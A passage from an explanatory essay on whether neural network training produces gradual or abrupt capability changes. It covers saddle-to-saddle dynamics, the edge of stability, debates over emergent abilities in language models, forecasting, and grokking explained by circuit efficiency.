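If both weights were exactly zero, the gradient would also be zero, and training would never start. This point is a saddle point of the loss, which is level there but slopes down in some directions and up in others, like the top of a mountain pass. When training starts near a saddle point, the gradient is small at first.

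Close to the saddle, the gradient is proportional to the current size of the weights. In the two-layer network, the output grows by about 0.2 percent per step from the beginning, so it doubles about every 350 steps. Growing from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 takes nearly 17 doublings, which look like a flat line on an ordinary graph but a straight upward line on a logarithmic one. Three more doublings would take the output to 0.8, although growth slows as it nears the target.

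With three layers, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, so the strength doubles very slowly at first and faster as the weights grow. Starting from 10⁻⁶, the first doubling takes about 20,600 steps, but going from 5 to 10 percent takes about 600. Saxe and colleagues write that once the strength has built up enough, "learning explodes rapidly".

Given this result, part of the argument from local steering counts against its own conclusion. New behaviour in these networks does grow out of what the network already does, and this causes the plateau and the fast rise. A network that has almost none of an ability gains almost none of it per step. Reinforcement learning is similar, since reward can strengthen an action only if the system sometimes takes it.

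The example is seriously limited because a linear network, however deep, can compute only what a single linear layer can. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in simulations of a network with a nonlinear function, tanh, between its layers, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. They also expected their solutions to become inaccurate once such a network leaves its roughly linear range.

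Depth also doesn't always make training slow. Saxe and colleagues trained deep linear networks to recognize handwritten digits. When the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the size of the signal passing through them, training time did not grow with depth. The long plateaus in the table come from depth combined with a weak initial signal, and developers choose starting weights partly to avoid that.

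### From one saddle to the next

Real data contain many patterns. In the equations of Saxe and colleagues, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, which is the degree of correlation between input and output. Suppose a two-layer network learns one pattern of strength 1 and another of strength 0.5, both starting at 10⁻⁶. It learns 90 percent of the stronger pattern by step 8,000 but doesn't reach 10 percent of the weaker one until about step 10,900. The loss curve therefore has two drops, with a second plateau between them.

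Jacot, Ged and colleagues proposed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) that deep linear networks with very small starting weights generally train this way. Training moves from one saddle to another, and at each new saddle the network represents one more independent pattern. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer network to fit a 10 × 10 grid of numbers built from three such patterns. The loss went through three plateaus, one for each saddle.

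They proved only the first part of this path, from the saddle at zero to the next one. For networks with more than three layers, they could guarantee this only with a probability of at least one half. They conjectured the rest and supported it with experiments. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) set out to describe every saddle and when each jump happens, but for a simplified kind of linear network.

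In the same paper, Jacot and colleagues describe conditions under which the argument from local steering is right. If a very wide network starts with larger weights, it begins close to a solution and far from any saddle. Its loss then falls steadily, without plateaus. With intermediate starting weights, plateaus remain but do not get longer as the network gets wider.

In their experiments, networks had to fill in a 30 × 30 grid containing a single pattern after seeing 20 percent of the entries. The networks that started with larger weights learned steadily, but they did about as badly on the missing entries as a guess of zero everywhere, or worse. The networks that started near a saddle came close to a perfect score as their width increased, because they learned the simplest pattern first. This is one artificial task, but it suggests that choosing the conditions for smooth learning can make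 networks generalise less well to data they haven't seen.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) found similar dynamics in nonlinear two-layer networks with small starting weights. During a plateau, inactive neurons slowly turn toward a useful direction. Then one grows rapidly, the network acquires a new feature, and the loss drops. With this account, they could also predict the order in which networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) learn the components of their solution.

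Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts in deeper nonlinear networks. They found that its length depends on the number of layers with small starting weights, not the total number of layers. With one such layer, shrinking its starting weights further does not lengthen the plateau much. With two, the plateau lengthens with the logarithm of the shrinkage, as in the two-layer example, even if the network has a hundred layers. With three or more, it lengthens as a power of the shrinkage. Doubling the correlation between input and output halves its length in every case.

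They tested these formulas on simulated networks with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they set a single constant using the wait from one starting scale, then predicted the waits for the other scales. The predictions matched the simulations closely. They also found that when a network has one output and the target combines several features, all the features leave the first saddle together instead of one after another, because the network at first responds only to a combined linear signal. This is a small example of several things improving at once, but it is very different from separate skills in physics and programming doing so.

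Rawal and DeWeese point out that the final model will lack anything that has not emerged by the time the computing budget runs out. In the two-layer example, the network has learned 2 percent of its task if the run stops at step 5,000 and 90 percent if it stops at step 8,000.

Training can look similar in practical architectures. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier work that found stepwise loss curves in several kinds of image network, depending on the scale of the initial weights. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by sudden success in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The network's attention, which selects the parts of the input to use, improved gradually before the loss fell. But no theory yet covers a whole training run in a realistic model. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still lists saddle-to-saddle learning throughout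 training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

### The edge of stability

Most of these results assume gradient flow, an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps, in which the loss never rises. In real training, the steps are large enough to overshoot, so the loss can rise.

Gradient descent lowered the loss (θ − 3)² steadily at a learning rate of 0.1, but it diverges at 1.1. Each step multiplies θ − 3 by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. At 1.1 the multiplier is −1.2, so θ moves from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.32, and swings ever wider. In general, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In a network with many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and researchers call the largest value the sharpness.

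In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness usually rose during training until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. From then on, the loss went up and down over short periods but still fell over long ones. They saw this in eleven network designs trained on a small set of photographs and in a transformer trained on text.

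Developers could avoid the unstable regime by taking much smaller steps, but training would be very slow. One standard image network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have required at least 16,622 steps, about 50 times as many.

Their exact rule applies only when every step uses the whole training set. In SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although larger steps still lead training into flatter regions. *The Road Taken* (2026) found edge-of-stability behaviour across several families of training methods, but departures from the theoretical threshold depended strongly on the method.

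Many individual training steps make the loss worse, so training is not a long series of small improvements. *Edge Flow* (2026) notes that the usual proof that a small enough step must lower the loss does not apply in this regime. But a temporary rise in the loss is not a new ability, and there is good evidence that training can follow an orderly path despite these oscillations.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, compare the process to bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley while moving along it. The bouncing pushes the network toward wider parts of the valley, where the bouncing dies down. When they averaged out the bounces, the network followed a smooth curve, which they call the central flow, and the loss never rose along it. Their equations accurately predicted the averaged loss of several practical architectures,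 though again only for training on the whole data set at each step.

They derived those equations informally. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the central flow more formally, assuming the valley is very sharp. *Edge Flow* offers a different model, which also reproduces the individual spikes in the loss.

An orderly path can still contain an abrupt change, so the orderly path that the central flow shows underneath the noise doesn't rule one out. The two-layer network's sharpness never exceeds 2, far below its instability threshold of 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. Its path is smooth and its loss falls at every step, yet it spends most of its time on a plateau.

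### What is left of the argument

The premise that each update is small and depends on the current network still holds, as long as "small" does not mean that each update is an improvement. So does the premise that new behaviour grows out of old behaviour. But these premises do not imply that behaviour must change gradually, because the linear networks satisfy both and still change abruptly. That conclusion requires an extra condition, such as a very wide network that starts far from any saddle.

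This shows only that a jump is possible. The two-layer network learns one association, and its equations don't show how often large models acquire important abilities this way. A large model might learn each pattern quickly while its overall loss falls smoothly, because the loss averages over many patterns learned at different times. It is also unclear how well the assumption of small starting weights fits a model that has already had a lot of training. Its weights are no longer small overall, but the particular combination that a new ability needs might still be almost absent. If so, that ability could follow a similar curve, though none of these proofs covers the case.

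The rise in the two-layer network weakens but does not refute the claim that developers can see a change coming. The rise lasts about 2,200 steps. Developers who saved a checkpoint every 500 steps would have five from the middle of it and time to react. If they saved one every 5,000 steps, they would see a network at 2 percent of its target and then one at 99.8 percent. They could have predicted the rise from the first few hundred steps by plotting the logarithm of the output, but only if they knew which output to plot.

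## Telling a jump in ability from a jump in the measurement

The best-known reports of sudden jumps in AI capabilities come from large language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. When a score rises abruptly, the model's behaviour may have changed abruptly, or the scoring rule may have made a gradual change look abrupt. Anyone judging a reported jump needs to check the scoring rule first, and also what the graph's horizontal axis measures. Most of these reports compare finished models of different sizes, while the argument from local steering is about one model during training.

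### Scores that stay flat and then rise

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They gathered results from several families of language models, each a series of similar models of increasing size, and plotted each model's score against its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Each point on their graphs represents a separate finished model.

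The main examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" are eight tasks that models attempted with at most a few worked examples in the prompt. They include arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Scores stay near chance for most model sizes and then rise well above it. On the arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, no GPT-3 or Chinchilla model beat chance, but a PaLM model with 540 billion parameters did.

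The points on these graphs are far apart. The Gopher family goes from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 280 billion, which took about 43 times as much compute to train. On MMLU, the smaller model scores no better than random guessing, and the larger one scores much higher. There is no model in between, so the graph can't show whether the ability rises steeply or steadily over that range.

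The model size at which an ability appears can also differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

Wei and colleagues call these rises phase transitions, by which they mean changes in behaviour that smaller systems gave no reason to expect. They make no claim about a short stretch of one training run. The word "emergent" is similarly ambiguous. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish sharp improvements with scale from capabilities the model wasn't specifically trained for. These two meanings correspond to the sharp left turn hypothesis's separate claims that capabilities improve abruptly and that they generalize widely.

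### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and an answer needs L correct tokens, then

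whole-answer accuracy = p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The expected number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the per-token error rate. Whole-answer accuracy stays near zero as that number falls from six to three, but it climbs quickly after that. The model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 might seem to lack the ability altogether, since it has a 78 percent chance of getting every answer wrong on a test of 200 questions.

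Schaeffer and colleagues examined the emergent abilities that a previous researcher had identified by hand on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of them appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Exact String Match gives credit only if the whole answer is right, and Multiple Choice Grade gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This share would be weaker evidence that the rules produce the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those rules anyway. A more direct test is to keep the models' answers fixed and change only the scoring rule.

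They did this with four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. On this measure, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

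"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" replaced Multiple Choice Grade with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and LaMDA's jumps on the tasks it rescored disappeared. The paper also created a jump by changing the metric for an image network whose accuracy improved smoothly with size. The network appeared to gain an ability suddenly when it got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

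An all-or-nothing rule does not always produce a jump, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes a pass-or-fail score as

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is an underlying continuous score and τ is the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5, the average of Z rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and Z follows a bell curve across questions. If the questions are much alike, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the pass rate goes from 2 to 98 percent. If they vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it goes only from 42 to 58 percent.

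Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but they don't claim that language models cannot have such abilities. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent. They also warn that a researcher could find a jump by chance, since BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

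### Replies to the metric explanation

Partial credit is sometimes the wrong measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. The edit distance is a single token, but the answer is off by 7,000. A plan may also fail if any of its 30 steps fails. For such tasks, the rise from 4 to 74 percent is a real change in what the system can get done.

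On this reply, gradual learning can still have sudden consequences. A system could become able to complete long tasks over a short part of a training run while its reliability at each step improved steadily. That would count against the claim that behaviour changes gradually, if behaviour means completed tasks. But it would support the claim that developers can see a change coming, provided they measure the steps as well as the outcomes.

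The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already scored three tasks with rules that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this evidence by showing in simulations that two common partial-credit rules, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, themselves exaggerate small changes in the error rate. Wei and colleagues also found that the loss on six tasks improved with model size even while accuracy stayed near chance, which supports the metric explanation. But on the three tasks in which the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve bent at about the size where accuracy jumped.

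Berti and colleagues describe stronger counterexamples. Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark. The jumps persisted under the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps on other tasks. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. How well the models learned the biographies changed sharply with both model size and the share of biographies in the mix, and the change was visible in the loss itself. Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues drew some accuracy curves on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest. Such a rise can be large even if it follows a predictable formula.

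*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the review, it is unsettled which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

A score can also jump for reasons that a smooth metric won't remove. Berti and colleagues summarize experiments by Lu and colleagues on 22 tasks, in which models showed almost no emergent abilities without worked examples in the prompt. Larger models had probably gained the ability to use the examples, more than a separate skill for each task. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends that researchers vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, separate easy questions from hard ones, and look for internal measures that change before the score does.

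### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of emergent abilities use one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The training data used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks generalizing well and others poorly.

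As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of networks that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network per size could therefore get a sharp curve or a smooth one, depending on the random seeds. The one real threshold was in depth, since no two-layer network learned to handle the longer numbers but some three-layer networks did.

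Zhao and colleagues then replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and the two groups remained. They found a similar split after randomly resetting the final layers of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and retraining it 80 times on news text with some multiple-choice questions. When those questions made up a tenth of the data, one group of models scored near zero on MMLU and the other scored at or above chance, which is 25 percent. The models near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this split shows little about knowledge or reasoning.

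These results contradict both the claim that a smooth measure always removes the jump and the assumption that an ability becomes available at the size where a single curve rises. But all the models were small, and the language models were only partly retrained. The split is also between finished networks. The successful ones must have diverged from the failing ones during training, but their final scores don't show how quickly.

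### Many models of different size, or one model over time

A graph of finished models shows only where each training run ended, not how the model got there. Larger models might learn an ability gradually and get further by the end, which would produce a rise with size but no jump within any run. A smooth curve across models, such as the scaling trends that Pope cites, can also hide jumps within runs.

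This limits what we can conclude from a comparison by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues also describe. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. Performance followed continuous but wavy curves. This is good evidence against a universal size at which abilities suddenly appear. But the models differed in design and training, so jumps at different sizes could cancel out in the average, and the comparison doesn't test for jumps within a training run.

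A preprint from May 2026 reports an abrupt difference across model sizes that loss curves do not show. It compares reasoning and truthfulness scores for 63 base models (language models not yet trained to act as assistants) from 16 families. Below about 3.5 billion parameters, models that did better at one did worse at the other, while above that size the two scores rose together. The confidence interval for this threshold is wide, from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and the threshold varied with architecture, training data and training recipe. One billion-parameter model trained on carefully selected data resembled models ten times its size. The study correlates benchmark scores of finished models, so it doesn't show that any model switched from one pattern to the other during training, or that truthfulness scores track alignment in general.

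Researchers can use comparisons across model sizes to learn about a single training run if they also have checkpoints. Du and colleagues tested their three models at many checkpoints and plotted the scores against the pretraining loss. On several tasks, models of all three sizes stayed near chance until their loss fell below about the same value, and then improved. If this holds generally, a loss threshold that separates small finished models from large ones is also one that a large model crosses during training.

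Even then, a score that rises sharply when plotted against loss may rise gradually over training steps, because loss usually falls quickly at first and slowly later. If a score climbs from chance to 60 percent while the loss falls from 2.2 to 2.1, and that fall takes a third of the run, the climb also takes a third of the run. Loss can also fail to predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

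*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects size and time most directly. The study used Pythia, a public set of models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, where the model had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability it gave to the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the jump took at most 0.7 percent of the run. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule cannot explain the jump.

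The jump came at different steps for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. This shows a simple way that jumps within runs can produce an emergent ability. If a small model would need 200,000 steps to learn something and its run stops at 143,000, it finishes without the ability, while a larger model that learns it at step 50,000 finishes with it. The tasks were narrow and the models very small, so the experiment doesn't show that broader abilities arise the same way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training under continuous measures, including average word length and the vocabulary the model uses.

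### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Finding a smooth curve after an ability has appeared is easier than predicting the ability beforehand. Wei and colleagues said they could not tell from their loss curves at what size accuracy would rise. The whole-answer formula can produce a forecast only if you know which task to test and how accurate the next model will be per token. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in per-token accuracy. For a 30-token answer, a predicted accuracy of 0.95 per token gives 21 percent, but the result would be 16 percent if the true figure were 0.94 and 29 percent if it were 0.96.

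Another approach is to fine-tune smaller models on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues, who found that this can make an ability appear at a smaller model size. This suggests that some smaller models have enough capacity for a task and lack only enough examples of it. The findings of Zhao and colleagues complicate forecasting, because near the threshold a forecaster would have to give the probability that a run succeeds as well as the score it would reach.

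In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a particular training run would acquire an ability. He trained 30 small transformers with different seeds on an artificial language and watched for induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A component that attends to the previous token formed first, typically 975 steps earlier. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within the window in all the other 15. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

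Howe then settled on the rule before running new tests. It was right in ten out of ten runs with a wider network and nine out of ten with a different artificial language. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten runs set up so that induction could not develop. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the alarm and the appearance of the ability, so a single lead time does not apply to every training setup.

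This single-author preprint shows that an abrupt change within a run can be predictable. Its method requires someone to know in advance which ability to expect and which internal component comes before it. Nobody has identified such a component for the wide generalization that Soares describes.

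## Grokking: a delayed jump in generalization, traced inside the network

Howe could forecast induction because he knew which component forms first. Researchers studying grokking have gone further by working out the whole algorithm that training produced in one small network, then tracking its growth throughout the run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting where this kind of tracking has worked most completely, which makes it a good place to check whether behaviour can change abruptly while the network itself changes gradually.

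### The discovery

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters each, to fill in the blanks of operation tables. As in a multiplication table, each entry gives the result of combining two items, such as dividing one number by another modulo 97. The network receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The researchers chose some entries at random for training and kept the rest for testing.

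In their best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to come close to perfect. From about step 100 to step 100,000, the test loss got worse. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had memorized its examples and learned nothing general.

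The rise looks like a cliff on the usual graph of this run, which has a logarithmic step axis. It began somewhere around step 100,000 and ended near step 1,000,000, so it could have taken up most of the run. The delay is extreme, but the rise is not abrupt in the sense of taking only a small share of the steps.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of the ways to combine two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set was between 25 and 30 percent of the table, removing another 1 percent of the data raised the median time to 99 percent test accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. Five such cuts would multiply that time by five to eight. The time to memorize the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On a few operations, such as x³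 + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when the training set was 95 percent of the operation's table.

Power and colleagues also tried many changes to the training method. The most effective was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. They deliberately left it out of the division example to show how late generalization can begin.

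### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. Each epoch, a full pass through the training data, was a single step. They used weight decay and trained for 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs.

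They then took the finished network apart to find out how it adds. The answer turned out to be trigonometry. Imagine a dial with 113 marks, on which each number is an angle. To add b to a, turn the dial to a and then turn it further by b. Going past the last mark brings the pointer back to zero, which is exactly what "modulo 113" requires. The network does the same thing in three stages:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far the dial turns for each unit.
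2. It combines these with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct sum.

A single slow dial would barely separate the correct answer from the number next to it. With k = 1, the two score 1 and 0.998. The network instead adds the results from five dials that turn at different rates, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

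Nanda and colleagues found that sums of these cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores the network gives to possible answers. They also tested the explanation by removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was only noise. Four more networks with different random seeds learned the same algorithm with other frequencies. This evidence about what a network computes is unusually good because it includes interventions as well as patterns in the weights.

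### A circuit that grows out of sight

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. One circuit in this network carries out the trigonometric algorithm. Early in training, the network also has memorizing circuitry, which produces the right answers only for the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the memorizing circuitry from the trigonometric circuit.

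Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the output except the five key frequencies. If it is low, the trigonometric circuit could do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five frequencies does little harm. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network still relies on memorized answers, and a rising one means that it has come to depend on the trigonometric circuit.

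The two measurements divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Rises | Begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

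The training loss and the test loss both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs, while the network steadily shifted from producing its training answers from memory to computing them with trigonometry. The circuit that does this computation was in place well before test performance improved.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The general circuit adds g to the right answer's score. The memorizing circuit adds m to the right answer's score on training questions, but to the wrong answer's score on test questions. Now let g rise steadily from 2 to 10 while m falls from 10 to 2. On training questions, the right answer always scores 12, so the network's performance doesn't change. On test questions, the network answers wrongly until g passes 6, and correctly from then on.

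Accuracy is an all-or-nothing score, so this is partly the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described for language models. But that can't be the full explanation, because test loss is a continuous measure and in the real network it also stayed high and then dropped suddenly. Inside the network, the sum of the squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and much faster during cleanup, as the memorizing parts disappeared. The restricted loss curve also bent when cleanup began. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is the gradual strengthening of a general mechanism, followed by the removal of the memorizing one, rather than a sudden shift. That describes the growth of the circuit well, but the removal was fairly quick.

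Cleanup lasted 4,600 epochs, which is a third of the time the network took to finish learning but only 12 percent of the full run. All five networks finished memorizing around epoch 1,400 but went through the later phases at different times.

Nanda and colleagues describe restricted loss and excluded loss as progress measures, quantities that change steadily before a transition and show that it is coming. They could define these measures only after analysing the finished network, because nobody knew beforehand which five frequencies it would use. They then applied the measures to earlier points in the run, so the measures explain this transition but did not predict it.

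### Why training abandons a solution that works

Once a network gets every training example right, gradient descent might seem to have nothing left to improve. It still does, for two reasons. The prediction loss is never exactly zero, so it can always fall a little further if the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. And with weight decay, the size of the parameters counts too. In simplified form, training reduces

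total loss = prediction loss + ½λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Greater confidence usually requires larger parameters, so the two terms pull in opposite directions.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used this conflict to explain grokking in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the correct answers with small parameters. In their account, grokking happens when the network can solve the training set with either a memorizing circuit or a general one, and the general one is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The network memorizes first because that is faster. Later, it can lower its total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, which raises test accuracy.

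To check that these conditions are enough, they built a very simple simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training questions. Training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. Each strength was the product of two numbers, like the output ab of the two-layer network described earlier, so a small starting value made a table slow to gain influence. With all three conditions in place, the simulation grokked. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables gained influence at the same speed, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

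The theory also predicts that memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because a memorizing circuit has to store something extra for every new example. A general circuit does not, so its efficiency should stay the same. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized, and others that used almost nothing but the general circuit. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, but the general ones did not.

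There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Training should eventually favor the general circuit on datasets larger than this, but on smaller ones it should favor memorization, even in a network that has already learned the general solution. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the full table for modular addition until they were perfect, then continuing with only a small part of it. The networks had already solved every example in the smaller set, but when it was small enough, they went back to memorizing and test accuracy fell almost to zero, which Varma and colleagues named ungrokking. As the theory predicted, the change from keeping the ability to losing it was sharp as they varied the dataset size, and it came at the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay.

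Under the theory, one circuit could still take over completely near the critical size, or the network could settle on a mixture and get some test questions right. Varma and colleagues looked for mixtures in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples. At least six runs ended with a mixture, which they call semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83 percent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or went through several plateaus, before generalizing fully.

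Ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking because the theory required it and it also appeared on several tasks besides modular addition. Semi-grokking is rare, was tested only on modular addition, and was not required by the theory. Still, because both predictions succeeded, circuit efficiency is one of the best-supported explanations in this field, at least for networks with weight decay. Whether competition between circuits counts as selection inside a single model is a separate question.

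Circuit efficiency explains why the general circuit eventually dominates, but not why it forms slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it forms slowly because a circuit often has several parts that are useful only together. Each part may develop slowly while the others are weak, then faster as they strengthen, like the weights in the deep linear networks.

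Their own experiments include a case that this idea has trouble explaining. They trained a network on random sequences in which one stretch repeats. The induction circuit that solves this task needs the previous-token component that Howe tracked and a second component that uses its output. Because the sequences are random, the first component is useless without the second, yet the circuit still formed. Nanda and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a randomly initialized network already contains faint, partial versions of many circuits, and training amplifies those that reduce the loss. They call the evidence for this only suggestive.

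### Grokking without weight decay

The division network that made grokking famous had no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole cause. But in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking came sooner with stronger weight decay, with averages ranging from roughly 3,000 to 20,000 epochs. Without any weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit did not form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory. They suggest that gradient descent has a weaker built-in tendency toward efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower.

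Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed a different cause in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weights grew overall, which doesn't fit a theory in which the network generalizes by shrinking its weights.

Their explanation depends on how far training changes a network's features, the internal quantities that it computes from its input. In what researchers call the lazy regime, the output of the network follows

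f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the starting parameters. The gradient on the right stays fixed at its starting value. The network therefore learns only new ways to combine the features it began with. That may be enough to fit the training examples, but if those features suit the task badly, it will do poorly on new ones. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. On this account, a network groks when it first fits its training set lazily and only later learns features that generalize.

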